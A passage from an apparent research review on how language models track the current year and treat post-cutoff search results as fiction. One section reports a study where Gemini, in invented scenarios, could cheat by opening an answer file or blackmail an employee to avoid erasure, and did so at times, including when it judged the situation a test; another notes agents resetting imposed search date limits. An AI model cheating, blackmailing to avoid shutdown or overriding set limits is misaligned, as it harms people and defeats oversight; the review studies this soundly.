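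Some difference between the pathways is unsurprising, because the model has to supply a verb for a given year in the tense test and a year in response to the declared-year prompts. It could store one value for the current year and still use it through different pathways in the two tasks. Changing the year is a better test, because a change to a shared value should affect both the verb tenses and the year the model gives.

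Models may also carry some internal information about how recently they learned something. *Fresh in memory* (2025) fine-tuned a model on six sets of facts, one after another. The average activations for the six sets lay along a straight line in the order of training. A simple classifier could tell names in the earliest set from names in the latest with over 90% accuracy, even for names it had not seen. But the training order matches the calendar only if the developer trains on older text first.

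### Three attempts to change the year

Van Adrichem and colleagues tried to move OLMo 2 1B to target years between 1900 and 2250.

In another test, the system prompt included "The current year is [target year]", for each of the 351 target years. A version of the model fine-tuned with this kind of prompt declared the right year in 94.6% of cases, but its associative year was right in only 1.7%, or six of the 351. (Another table in the paper gives 94.0% and 2.0% for the same model.) A version not fine-tuned with such prompts declared the right year about half the time, and its associative year was right in 1.4% of cases. The associative year stayed between 2019 and 2030 whatever year the prompt gave.

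The researchers fine-tuned eight versions of the model on conversations with all the years shifted by a fixed amount, between 35 years back and 200 years forward. The declared year came within one year of the target in all eight versions, but the associative year matched only in the version with a target of 2029.

**Editing the weights.** Some methods change particular associations in a model's weights without fully retraining it. The researchers used one called ROME to change the single statement about the current year, and another called MEMIT to change the links between many years and their tenses. The ROME edit produced the correct declared year for all eight targets but left the associative year between 2020 and 2023. The MEMIT edit brought the associative year within six years of every target but left the declared year at 2022 or 2023.

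Each cell in this table gives the declared year first and the associative year second. The system-prompt column is for the version whose fine-tuning included such prompts.

| Target | System prompt | Shifted training | Edit to declared year | Edit to tenses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 1988 / 2022 | 1988 / 2020 | 1988 / 2023 | 2023 / 1988 |
| 2008 | 2008 / 2020 | 2008 / 2020 | 2008 / 2022 | 2023 / 2005 |
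| 2041 | 2041 / 2024 | 2041 / 2040 | 2041 / 2020 | 2023 / 2041 |
| 2058 | 2058 / 2030 | 2058 / 2050 | 2058 / 2022 | 2023 / 2060 |
| 2223 | 2223 / 2023 | 2223 / 2022 | 2223 / 2020 | 2022 / 2223 |

Shifted training seems to do well for 2041 and 2058, but the associative year only shows where the tenses cross over. The researchers also scored the tenses over all N years from 1900 to 2250, where p(y) is the probability the model gave to the correct tense for year y:

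score = −(1/N) Σ ln p(y)

A perfect model scores 0, and one that always gives past and future equal probability scores about 0.69. After shifted training, the model scored 1.24 for the 2041 target and 1.52 for 2058. Its tenses crossed over near the right year, but across the whole range they were worse than an even split. With the edit to the tenses, the model scored 0.10 or less for every target.

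The weight edits are the strongest evidence that the two years are separate, because each year could be changed without changing the other. The edits are reported separately, so applying both to one model might set both years.

They also tried the system prompt on larger and newer models. These are the percentages of the 351 target years that each model matched exactly:

| Model | Declared year | Associative year |
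|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 100% | 15.7% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 28.8% | 1.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 23.1% | 39.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 31.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.6% | 25.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 0.8B | 57.0% | 0.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 34.5% | 36.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 100% | 0.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 100% | 53.3% |

The results don't improve steadily with size. Qwen 3.5 9B always declared the right year but almost never changed its tenses to match, while the 27B version did both for more than half the targets. In Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3.5 2B, the associative year was right more often than the declared year, slightly in one model and clearly in the other, so the declared year isn't always easier to change. The scoring is strict, since an associative year that moved 50 years but missed the target by one counts as a failure.

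### What this means for larger models

A model can name the right year but still write as if it were an earlier one. Asking it for the date is therefore a weak check on whether it will treat last year's events as past. But van Adrichem and colleagues tested open models with at most 27 billion weights, without search, on short sentence openings. They did not show that this mismatch causes errors in deployed systems. It might contribute when a model dismisses real search results as fiction, but they did not test that.

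Larger models can at least place events relative to a present. *Structured yet Bounded Temporal Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) tested four models, including Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on how similar past and future events seemed to "now". The models consistently distinguished the present from events up to about 50 years away, but were less consistent beyond that.

An earlier paper, *Time Awareness in Large Language Models* (Herel, Bartek and Mikolov, 2024), tested whether models connect events with dates. It placed each of 1,150 events from 2022 and 2023 after the words "It is [month] [year] and" and checked which of the 24 months made the sentence most likely. The best model, the base version of Llama 3.1 70B, picked the right month 39.7% of the time, compared with about 4% by chance. Although fine-tuning gave OLMo 2 a stable declared year, versions of these models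 fine-tuned to follow instructions did worse on this test. Gemma 2 27B, for example, fell from 31.0% to 17.6%.

A model may also answer from an older year's facts even when it has newer ones. In *Set the Clock*, Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) found that Llama 2's answers fitted 2019 best, although its training data ran to September 2022. They fine-tuned it on 2022 answers, mainly to questions it already had some chance of getting right. Its score on other questions about 2022 rose by up to 62%, even though the prompts contained no date. The model evidently had much of the newer knowledge but didn't use it by default.

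*ViAdminShift* found the same habit in much newer and larger models, using Vietnam's 2025 merger of provinces. The researchers turned reasoning off, put the current date in the system prompt and asked which province a ward was in. Ten of 12 models gave only the old province in 68–100% of their answers, even though all 12 had shown in another test that they knew about the reform. When reasoning was on and the question itself included "as of" a recent month, seven of eight models never gave only the old province.

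This test covers facts, not verb tense, and it used 80 wards with one run per model. The questions also named a district that the reform had abolished, so a model could reasonably assume they were about the old map. When the questions used a ward's new name and left out the district, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 nearly always gave the new province first. That assumption doesn't explain the answers from DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which still gave only the old province for 82% of the new names that had also existed before the reform.

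A model may also fail to interpret a partial date in a question relative to the present. *Was Barack Obama still serving as president in December?*, an informal post on the forum LessWrong, reports that GPT-4.1 answered "Yes" to the question in its title, although most people would take "December" to mean the most recent one. The post reports similar behaviour in GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, but is based on few systematic tests.

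In one example, the author asked GPT-4.1 whether the people ruling Germany on the 7th of December were Nazis. The model gave "yes" a probability of 100%, but only 20% when the date was the 12th. The author suggests that it guessed the question was about 1941, because Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December that year.

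## Search results from after training, and models that treat them as fiction

A search-equipped model often reads about events that are missing from its training text, such as a change of president or the renaming of a government department. It can accept the results and answer from them, or reject them as mistaken, satirical or fake. It can also repeat what the pages report in its answer while treating them as an invented scenario in its reasoning.

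A model that treats a search result as hypothetical can give the same answer, word for word, as one that accepts it, so a user who sees only the answer may never notice. Rejection is easier to notice because the answer is out of date, but a model that has no search tool, or doesn't use the one it has, will also give an outdated answer. Supplying the newer evidence may be enough to correct those models. It may not be enough for a model that disbelieves a correct page, meaning that it reasons or answers as though the page were false.

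### Gemini 3 without search

The best-known case of a model refusing to accept the date began with search switched off. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Gemini 3 a day before its release in November 2025, according to Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025). When he told the model that it was 2025, it insisted that it was still 2024 and repeatedly dismissed his attempts to prove the date, according to The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*. It also accused him of trickery and gaslighting. Once it had access to current information, it accepted the date, expressed astonishment and apologised, according to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*.

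Without search, the model had only Karpathy's word and whatever he showed it, and a user can make up both. Some caution was reasonable, but the model still misjudged how likely a later date was, since any model in use should expect the current date to be later than its training data. The model rejected a user's evidence, but search results changed its answer, so the case is not an example of a model rejecting search results.

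Users of Google's developer forum have described similar trouble in routine work. In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, one user shared a picture from a security camera, and the model replied that the year on it was wrong. After the user played along, the model's eventual explanation was that it was in April 2024 and receiving information from 2025. Another user noticed that the Gemini app gave the right date while AI Studio, Google's site for developers, did not. A reply attributed the difference to the app's tools, which include search.

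A forum user called raoul showed AI Studio an image of a log with a 2026 date. The model treated the date as a bug, tried to fix it and would not make the changes raoul wanted.

The post *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future* describes a coding agent that was converting a website to another text format. It offered to add references for the author's statements about a war, but the links it supplied led to missing pages. The model then explained that it had assumed 2026 was in the future. The ordinary Gemini app supplied several real, current links when the author asked it.

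Antigravity has a search function, but the post doesn't show whether the agent used it. The agent may not have searched, or it may have dismissed the results as false. The model's explanation is weak evidence because it came after the mistake, and models also invent references on old subjects.

### Denying the capture of Nicolás Maduro

United States forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), an article from Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, reports that the magazine WIRED asked several chatbots about the capture within hours. ChatGPT, which could search the web, replied, "That didn't happen." Perplexity, an assistant built around web search, also denied it and suggested that any such claims came from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios. In *Why ChatGPT can’t be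 trusted with breaking news*, the AI critic Gary Marcus says that Claude and Google's chatbot did not make this mistake.

WIRED attributed the errors to the models' cutoffs (September 2024 for this version of ChatGPT). The Tow Center disagreed. When it asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the Tow Center concluded that the system had failed to trigger a search the first time.

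Searching costs money and slows the reply, so chatbot companies use automated routing to decide which questions need a search. A Perplexity spokesperson told WIRED that the company's system had flagged the question as "likely fraud". According to CJR, the model may then have used less computation on it and answered from old data.

The Tow Center's comparison rests on one question asked twice, and far more reports were online by the second attempt. ChatGPT could have searched on 3 January and found too little. Still, the change is more simply explained by a model not searching than by a model treating search results as false. Perplexity's mention of misinformation does read like the response of a model that had retrieved the news and treated it as false. A researcher needs a record of what the model retrieved to tell these two explanations apart.

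A model may also deny that an event happened because its search found nothing. *Detecting and Explaining Fake News Short Videos with Multimodal Content* (2026) reports that its search-equipped model treated a lack of evidence as disproof and stopped searching too soon. In one test, a video claimed that an asteroid had hit the moon. The model reasoned that this would be worldwide news, found no credible report and correctly called the video fake. The same reasoning can give the wrong answer in the first hours after a real event.

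### Search on, and the news taken for a scenario

In February 2026, a user with search switched on asked Gemini 3 Pro some ordinary questions about current affairs, then opened the reasoning the model displays alongside its answers.

| Subject of the question | How the displayed reasoning treated the search results |
|---|---|
| Who leads the US Department of War | Pages from 2026 that mentioned a second Trump term looked like satire or an alternate reality |
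| The leading language models | GPT-5.2 and Grok 4 were speculative models from hypothetical scenarios |
| The vice president hosting *The Charlie Kirk Show* | The results were almost certainly simulated, and the model was probably being tested |
| The most surprising events of 2026 so far | The user might want predictions or fiction, or the system clock might be wrong |

The answer to the first question was correct, and the user found that Gemini nearly always reached a reasonable answer, though it took a lot of time and text to do so.

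The prompt for the question about the vice president gave the correct date, 12 February 2026, but the model treated the date as part of the fiction and as further evidence of a test. In other cases, a date in the prompt can change what a model gives as the current year.

The model's reasoning about the events of 2026 included a plan to write a forecast as current news and to add scheduled events. Such an answer could report a scheduled event as having already happened, and the user wouldn't be able to tell from the wording.

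One person chose these examples from one model, so they don't show how often this occurs. The displayed reasoning may also leave out some of what determined the answer. But the examples do show that a model can still disbelieve search results when the search succeeds and the date is correct, and that a test scoring only final answers would usually miss this.

### Correct evidence, wrong verdict

The closest thing to a controlled test of disbelief is in *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, by Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026). They collected 3,995 true claims from Wikipedia's current events page about events in 2024 and 2025, all after the training cutoffs of the seven models they tested. When a model called a claim false without evidence, they gave it the correct source text and asked again.

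They also ran the opposite test on older claims from fact-checking sites, giving models false evidence against answers they had got right. The last column below covers cases where the model had given the same correct answer every time.

| Model | Still wrong after correct evidence about a new event | Kept a correct answer despite false evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 75% | 49% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74% | 56% |
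| Mistral-7B | 64% | 72% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 44% | 40% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43% | 72% |
| Qwen3-32B | 11% | 51% |
| Llama 3 8B | 3% | 30% |

Llama 3 8B accepted nearly all the true news, but it also gave up most of its correct answers when the evidence was false. A model that accepts whatever it reads will do well on recent events and badly on misinformation, so developers can't judge a fix for disbelief by the middle column alone.

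Gemini 2.5 Flash seems to have been especially resistant to evidence about new events. When its first answers were wrong and inconsistent, correct evidence fixed 60% of its errors on the older claims but only 24% on the new ones. When its first answers were consistently wrong, the figures were 44% and 29%. But the two sets differ in more than age, and a model may return "false" because it treats the evidence as insufficient rather than made up. All seven models are also well behind those of December 2026.

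### Search results that newer models never read

Later studies suggest that newer models more often fail to look for recent evidence, or to read it, than reject it. *BlindToChange* (Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi, 2026) tested eight leading models on recent deaths and departures from office, with a direct question and an indirect request for each event. For the computer scientist Tony Hoare, who died on 5 March 2026, the direct question was whether he was alive, and the indirect request was for veteran British computer scientists who could write a foreword to a new book.

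The researchers used only events that happened after a model's cutoff, and only requests where the model named the person every time with search off. If the model left the person out with search on, it had probably found the news.

At high reasoning effort, the models answered at least 96.5% of the direct questions about deaths correctly in nearly every configuration. On indirect requests, accuracy with each model's own search tool was lower by a median of 27.5 percentage points, and by 40.5 points at low effort. The models recommended dead people for future work because they hadn't checked whether those people were alive. In a version where the models all used the same search tool, not checking this directly accounted for more than 75% of the errors in 13 of 15 configurations. Claude Opus 4.7 didn't search at all for 23% of these requests, even at high effort.

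*Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) examined what happens after a search, using 225 facts that had changed since 16 February 2026, such as footballers' clubs and company revenues. Every prompt included the date. Excluding claims it said it couldn't verify, GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, judged 55.7% of claims correctly without search and 97.5% with it. It must therefore have rarely rejected the news outright on these questions.

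Luna searched every time it could, but in 53.6% of those runs it opened no page and relied on the short extracts in the search results. In one run, it received 18 results, opened none, and wrongly confirmed that Alex Chriss was chief executive of PayPal, five months after Enrique Lores had taken over.

Walters and colleagues also gave Luna and six configurations of open models the same stored search results. Answers were out of date 6.4% of the time when the model opened no page, and 1.3% when it cited a page it had opened. To test whether reading the page caused the difference, they put the page directly into the prompt for 50 claims about athletes' former clubs. Gemma 4 31B had endorsed 14 of the 50 outdated claims when it had to choose pages from a list, but endorsed none when given the page. For the much smaller Qwen3-8B, errors fell only from 16 of 49 to eight.

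Some models therefore read the right page and still give the old answer. To see how this happens, the researchers wrote prompts that stated a player's old club and included the player's current Wikipedia page. They converted the activations at each layer into scores for the two clubs. When Qwen3-8B failed, the new club scored higher early in the upper layers, but the old club overtook it in the last few. The page affected the computation but didn't determine the answer, which can happen without the model treating the page as fiction. But because the prompt also stated the old club, the test can't separate the influence of the training data from that of the prompt.

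*Look It Up* (2025), an earlier study, supports the same conclusion. The four models it tested usually searched when asked 288 questions about events after their cutoffs, but their accuracy stayed below 70%. Poor queries and poor choice of sources caused more of the errors than misuse of the retrieved text.

None of these studies measured how often a model answers correctly while calling the news hypothetical, and none included Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4. The evidence from 2026 suggests that models with good search results don't often flatly deny recent events, but it doesn't show whether the newest models still treat the present as a hypothetical scenario in their reasoning.

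### Why a model might doubt the present

One explanation is that training data ending in 2024 mentions 2026 only in forecasts, plans and fiction, so a news report from 2026 resembles those more than it resembles the news in that data. The verb counts from OLMo 2's training data, described in the previous section, support part of this explanation. *CANDY* (2025), a study of Chinese fact-checking, also describes models favouring frequently seen information over a date the user supplied.

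Every model lacks news from after its cutoff, yet the error rates of the seven models in Sun and colleagues' test ran from 3% to 75%. Something besides that gap must affect whether a model believes unfamiliar news.

Post-training could be part of the reason some models treat search results from after their training as fiction. Developers train models to challenge false premises and to resist prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in a web page or document to take control of the model. A model trained this way might treat any page that contradicts its training data as suspect. This would explain why models differ, but none of the studies compared the same model before and after such training.

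The indirect evidence is thin. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* reports that OLMo 2 never declined to name recent winners and office-holders before fine-tuning, and declined 54% of the time afterwards. Fine-tuning made the model more cautious about recent facts, but declining to answer is different from calling a correct source false.

Fact-checking results are also inconclusive. *RealFactBench* (2025) found that performance fell sharply on claims from after the models' cutoffs, while *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) found that GPT-4o was more accurate on later claims (80%) than on earlier ones (73%). A tendency to call unfamiliar claims false could produce either result, depending on how many of the later claims were actually false.

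Frequent testing is another possible cause. Developers put models through many invented scenarios, and after enough of them a model might treat odd details as signs of a test. In February 2026, Gemini's displayed reasoning included the date as a reason to suspect a test. This is direct evidence that a date can prompt the suspicion, but it doesn't show where the habit came from. A researcher could measure the date's effect by giving a model the same task with dates before and after its cutoff and counting how often its reasoning mentions a test.

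### When ordinary use looks like a test

Safety researchers often put a model in an invented situation where it could cheat or cause harm, and watch what it does. They worry that a model that recognises the test will behave better than it would in real use. If a model also mistakes real use for a test, researchers can no longer tell the two apart by looking for remarks such as "this is a test" in its reasoning.

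Suspecting that a situation is artificial doesn't always improve a model's behaviour. Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team tested Gemini in three sets of invented situations and used another model to judge its actions and reasoning. In one set, Gemini had to guess a number between 1 and 1,024 from unreliable hints, and could cheat by opening the file that contained the answer. In another, it could blackmail an employee to avoid being erased. When Gemini clearly reasoned that the situation was artificial, it acted unethically almost as often as it did overall.

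Gemini's behavior depended on the kind of artificial situation it described. It avoided unethical actions when it flagged a possible trap, and took fewer when it flagged a possible safety test. It took more when it treated the situation as a puzzle or as role-play in a simulation with no real consequences. Its reasoning was sometimes inconsistent. In one run, it identified an ethics test, then manipulated the data anyway and called the puzzle clever.

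The team didn't establish that these beliefs caused the behaviour. The situations really were invented, so the results also don't show what Gemini does when it wrongly doubts a real one. But "simulation" is one of the labels Gemini 3 Pro applied to real news in February. If the link the team found is causal, a model that applied this label to a real office and a real employee's files might take risks it would avoid if it recognised the situation as real.

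A safety test set in a year the model knows well may not raise the suspicion that today's date would in actual use, so the results could make the model look safer or less safe than it is. Running each situation with both dates would show whether the date changes what the model does.

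## Dating the evidence that search returns

A model that relies on its search results can still give an outdated answer if it misjudges how old they are. The error can arise at any step. The model may search for the wrong year, or the search engine may rank an old page first. The page may reach the model with no date or a misleading one. Even when two passages have correct dates, the model may answer from the older one.

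### The year in the query

In May 2025 a user of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, noticed that Claude Sonnet 4 kept adding "2024" to its web searches, as in `supabase cli macos homebrew 2024`. According to the forum thread, *Cursor+Sonnet4 thinks it's 2024?* (2025), telling the model the date seemed to help, and a reply said that Cursor's prompt didn't include the date.

The thread doesn't show how often this happens, and a search for installation instructions may well return useful results even with the wrong year. But a search for "finance minister 2024" might mislead the model, because it would return pages that correctly name the minister of 2024, and nothing in them would indicate that the year was wrong.

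Leaving the year out of a query can also cause errors when the question is about the past. Fan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Time Travel?*, tested small search agents on Chinese law, where the right answer depends on which version of a statute was in force. About two thirds of the 1,664 test questions named a year. On each of the test's two parts, the existing agents wrote only 97 to 227 queries with any reference to time. An agent that the researchers trained on law from different periods wrote 502 on one part and 537 on the other. These are total counts, so they partly reflect how often each agent searched.

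### Search tools that stop at a date

Some search tools accept a date limit and return only pages from before it. Xian, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring temporal effects of agent knowledge by date-controlled tool use*, tested how this limit affects an agent's work. They took abstracts of papers about scientific breakthroughs from 2000 to 2024, hid half or three quarters of the words, and had the agent fill the gaps with help from Google results. They set the date limit before or after the paper's publication and scored how closely the completed text matched the original in meaning, with 1 as a perfect match.

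In the easier version, GPT-3.5 scored between 0.66 and 0.78 on papers from 2015, depending on the limit. The abstract with its gaps unfilled also scored 0.66, so at the lowest-scoring limit the agent's work did not improve the score. GPT-4o scored between 0.91 and 0.93 at every limit.

Some of that stability may come from GPT-4o having seen the papers in training. In one run, the agent had to complete an abstract about the Denisovans, an extinct group of humans identified from remains in a Siberian cave. With the limit set before 2008, the search returned nothing useful. The agent reasoned that the discovery was not yet known at that date, then completed the abstract using what it had learned in training.

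The agents also tended to reset the date limit themselves, so the researchers had to add an instruction forbidding it. When they let agents choose which year to search, a prompt to reason step by step raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on the 2015 papers from 0.78 to 0.86 but lowered GPT-3.5's from 0.79 to 0.61. All these models are old, and newer ones may handle date limits better.

### Which pages come first

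In *HOH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) built a search engine over current and past versions of Wikipedia articles, and at first ranked documents only by how well they matched the query. The top five results included a document with the current answer for 87% of questions and one with an outdated answer for 88%.

The researchers then made the engine rank older documents lower. This reduced the share of questions with an outdated answer in the top five to 50%, but it also reduced the share with a current answer to 70%, probably because the change also pushed down old documents that were still correct.

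Some systems have a language model reorder the search results. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, tested whether a date alone changes that order. Seven models each ranked 100 passages. The researchers then added invented publication dates, running year by year from 1926 for the top passage to 2025 for the last, and had each model rank the passages again. The average date in the top ten moved later by 0.8 to 4.8 years, and one passage moved 95 places.

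The researchers conclude that all seven models favour recent text, but the design exaggerates the effect. The oldest dates started at the top, so even a random reshuffling would make the top ten newer.

A second experiment has a similar weakness. Four models chose between two equally relevant passages, and the researchers then dated the preferred one 1980 and the other 2025. The models switched to the other passage in 9% to 25% of pairs, but in some of those pairs they might have switched after any change to the text. Repeating the test with the dates swapped would show how much of the switching was due to recency.

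Fang and colleagues note that correcting a typo can reset a page's date. If the bias is real, a website owner could exploit it this way.

### Old copies and missing dates

When a model opens a page, it may receive a stored copy. Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026), in *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, asked AI search services about web pages the researchers controlled, changed the pages, and asked again. OpenAI's service began giving updated answers after about 30 minutes, while Anthropic's and xAI's kept giving outdated ones for a day or more.

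The researchers also measured delays using public pages that show a number that only goes up, such as the length of a blockchain. OpenAI's answers were typically about an hour behind, xAI's about eight hours and Anthropic's about eleven, while Google's were nearly always current. The answers don't show how old the copy of the page is. These delays rarely matter when someone asks for a minister's name, but they can make the answer wrong on the day the minister resigns.

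Conversion to plain text can also remove the page's own date. Many websites put the publication date in JSON-LD, a block of structured data that browsers don't display. Chen and colleagues hid codes in such blocks, and none of the services from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI could report them, probably because the services discard the blocks during conversion. About 40% of the popular homepages the researchers checked contained JSON-LD.

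Many web pages have no recoverable date. In *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, Lu and Setiawan (2026) looked for the publication dates of 5,565 pieces of web evidence in a fact-checking dataset.

| Best available sign of the publication date | Share of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Date in the web address | 9.6% |
| Publication date in the page's hidden data | 28.8% |
| Less specific date on the page | 1.7% |
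| Only the date when an archive copied the page | 40.5% |
| None | 19.4% |

Only 40% of the evidence had a date from the page itself or its URL. An archive date shows that the page existed by then, but the page could be years older. Most of the usable dates came from hidden data, which includes the JSON-LD blocks that the three services seem to discard. Fact-checking evidence may differ from ordinary search results, so these shares are only a rough guide to the web as a whole.

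A page with a correct publication date can still contain information added later. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* shows an article dated January 2024 that contains news from October 2024. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) reports that about a third of the pages returned by date-limited searches contained information from after the cutoff date.

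### The date of collection

Some tools give the model the time they fetched a page. This collection date doesn't show how old the text is. A tool might fetch an old copy of an article today after storing a newer version yesterday, so the older text would have the later collection date.

*Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* (Oh, Jwa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such dates mislead models. The researchers gave a model two versions of a Wikipedia page, each with its correct revision date, and asked a question that the newer version answered. One question was which team the ice hockey player Jordan Harris played for on 16 July 2025. A 2024 version listed him with the Columbus Blue Jackets, and a July 2025 version with the Boston Bruins.

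The researchers gave one version of each page a collection date of 16 July and the other 17 July, then swapped the dates and changed nothing else. When the older version had the date that matched the question, accuracy across 595 pages fell by 38 to 51 percentage points in all five open models. Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy fell from 77% to 28%.

The models seem to have favoured the version whose collection date matched or was close to the date in the question. A simple preference for the latest or earliest collection date doesn't explain the result, because accuracy still fell by 29 to 40 points when the researchers used the question date and the day before it, which made the matching date the later of the two. Telling the models not to choose by collection date made little difference.

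Turning on reasoning mode cut Qwen3.5-35B's loss from 30 points to 11. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 showed only small effects, so this error may matter little for the leading models. But developers often use smaller open models to save money, and the test used clearly labelled revision dates, which most web pages lack.

### "Last year" counted from the wrong day

Articles often give dates relative to the day of writing. In an article from May 2023, "last year" means 2022. If a model reads the article in December 2026 and counts from that day, it gets 2025. To convert the phrase correctly, the model needs the date when the author wrote the sentence, which may be missing.

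Older date-finding software makes the same mistake. *Time as Structure* (2026) describes a program that filled in the missing year in phrases such as "by 31 March". It used one reference date for every document, so it placed a date from a 1984 legal text in 2020. The researchers replaced that reference date with the earliest full date in each document, which worked for 43 of 45 documents. This method suits legal texts, which tend to include their own dates, but a news article may open with an event from decades earlier.

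Language models can also combine a relative phrase with the date of the document. *From UNDRR Reports to Event Records* (2026) used a language model to extract disasters from United Nations reports. One report mentioned events "in the past two years", and for six of its seven events the model wrote "past two years before 2010-10". That is a fair reading of the report, but a program that looks for a date in the phrase could record all six disasters as happening in October 2010.

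The same paper flags reports in which every extracted event is dated to the report's publication year. The model may have copied the year from the cover, or the report may be about that year. If a drought lasted from 2015 to 2018, a publication year within that period would be correct even if the model had copied it from the cover, so checking the answer wouldn't reveal how the model got it.

Errors also spread when a text dates one event by another, as in "two weeks after the merger". *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that one wrong link between events corrupts every date or ordering that depends on it.

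### Current and outdated passages side by side

Ouyang and colleagues' benchmark measures how a model responds when it is given both the current answer and an older one. Its questions come from monthly copies of Wikipedia, starting in June 2024. Software finds sentences that changed between two copies, and a small classifier removes edits that don't change a fact. A language model then writes a question whose answer differs between the two versions. For example, an edit to Russell Westbrook's article changed his basketball team from the Los Angeles Clippers to the Denver Nuggets, so the question was which team he plays for. The Nuggets sentence is the current evidence and the Clippers sentence is the outdated evidence.

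The full set has 96,124 questions, and the researchers tested models on 10,000 of them. The prompt included today's date, the date each passage was last modified, and an instruction to prefer the most current information. The table compares two conditions. In both, the model has one passage with the current answer and a second that is either on a similar subject but doesn't answer the question, or outdated.

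| Model | Correct, similar passage | Correct, outdated passage | Wrong, similar passage | Wrong, outdated passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93% | 83% | 4% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 68% | 5% | 17% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 80% | 56% | 4% | 22% |

In the remaining cases, the model expressed uncertainty. Extra text alone reduced accuracy only slightly. Llama 3.1 70B still answered 93% of questions correctly when given six similar passages instead of one.

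The order of the passages also affected accuracy, but in opposite directions for different models. Llama 3.1 70B was right 90% of the time with the newest passage first and 75% with the oldest first. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the figures were 42% and 70%. Sorting results by date could therefore make one model more accurate and another less so.

Recognising an outdated passage doesn't always stop a model from using it. The researchers asked the models separately whether each passage was current. When Llama 3.1 70B correctly called the old passage outdated but failed to recognise the new one as current, it gave a wrong answer 36% of the time, compared with 4% when it judged both correctly.

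The outdated passages here are earlier versions of the same article, so they closely resemble the current ones. Real search results vary more, which could make the old ones easier to spot, but they seldom have such reliable dates. The models are small or old by the standards of December 2026. A newer paper, *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026), found the same kind of error in two models answering from stored notes. Replacing an unrelated note with an obsolete one made both less accurate, and each answer that changed from right to wrong gave the obsolete value.

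### When sources disagree because one is old

Sources can disagree for reasons other than age. In *DRAGged into Conflicts*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) collected Google results for 458 questions. Trained annotators then judged whether and why the sources conflicted, attributing 62 cases to outdated information, 115 to differing opinions or research findings, and five to misinformation.

When sources conflict because opinions differ, the model should present the debate. When they conflict because one is out of date, it should give the current answer and may mention the older one. One model, when asked how many people had visited the International Space Station, reported 258 as of May 2022, then added that other sources gave more than 260, as though the count were disputed. A better answer gave 279 as of March 2024 and described the lower figures as older.

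Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning on, responded in the desired way to 74% of the conflicts caused by outdated information or misinformation, which the researchers scored together. Telling it the type of conflict raised this only to 80%, but raised its score on conflicting opinions from 36% to 88%. A hint that a question is disputed indicates how to answer it, but after a hint that some source is out of date, the model still has to work out which one.

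### When the newest text is the wrong text

The newest page may be accurate and still not answer the question. *EvolveBench* (Zhu, Liao and colleagues, 2025) tested this with facts that change over time, such as heads of state, company executives and athletes' teams. It asked models who held a position on a past date and supplied a paragraph about the current holder. For example, a question about the US president in July 2007 came with text about Donald Trump's election in November 2024. It also did the reverse, asking about the present and supplying text about an earlier holder.

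The table shows accuracy for five of the 15 models tested.

| Model | Past date, no text | Past date, later text | Present, no text | Present, earlier text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% | 57% | 71% | 62% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67% | 61% | 69% | 60% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 55% | 27% | 55% | 39% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 11% | 53% | 42% |
| Phi-4 | 48% | 10% | 51% | 43% |

On average, later text cut accuracy from 58% to 33%, and earlier text cut it from 60% to 49%. The models therefore had more trouble ignoring text that was too new than text that was too old, and a rule that favours the newest page would make that problem worse.

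Dates in the text helped some models. When Zhu and colleagues removed them from the later text, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 57% to 46%, and the share of its answers that repeated the wrong holder rose from 15% to 40%. Phi-4 repeated the wrong holder 78% of the time even with the dates included. GPT-4o had written these paragraphs to match the subject of each question. Text from an actual Wikipedia search hurt most models' performance less, probably because much of it was plainly irrelevant.

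Research agents, which run many searches and write a report, made similar mistakes in 2026. *LifeSearch* (2026) found that agents sometimes used current web data when the task set an earlier cutoff, and Hy4 Preview did so most noticeably. Such data could be accurate on the day of the search but wrong for the period in the report. *DeepFact* (2026) lists relying on an out-of-date source and comparing data from incompatible periods as separate errors in such reports. An agent that always chose the newest source would avoid the first error but could still make the second.

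Applying the law from the wrong period can reverse the outcome of a case. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) found that models with web search did much better on recent legal questions than on older ones. It suggests that search engines return the current version of a statute even when the question is about an earlier one. It found mixed evidence that the models themselves prefer recent law.

### Three pages, three office-holders

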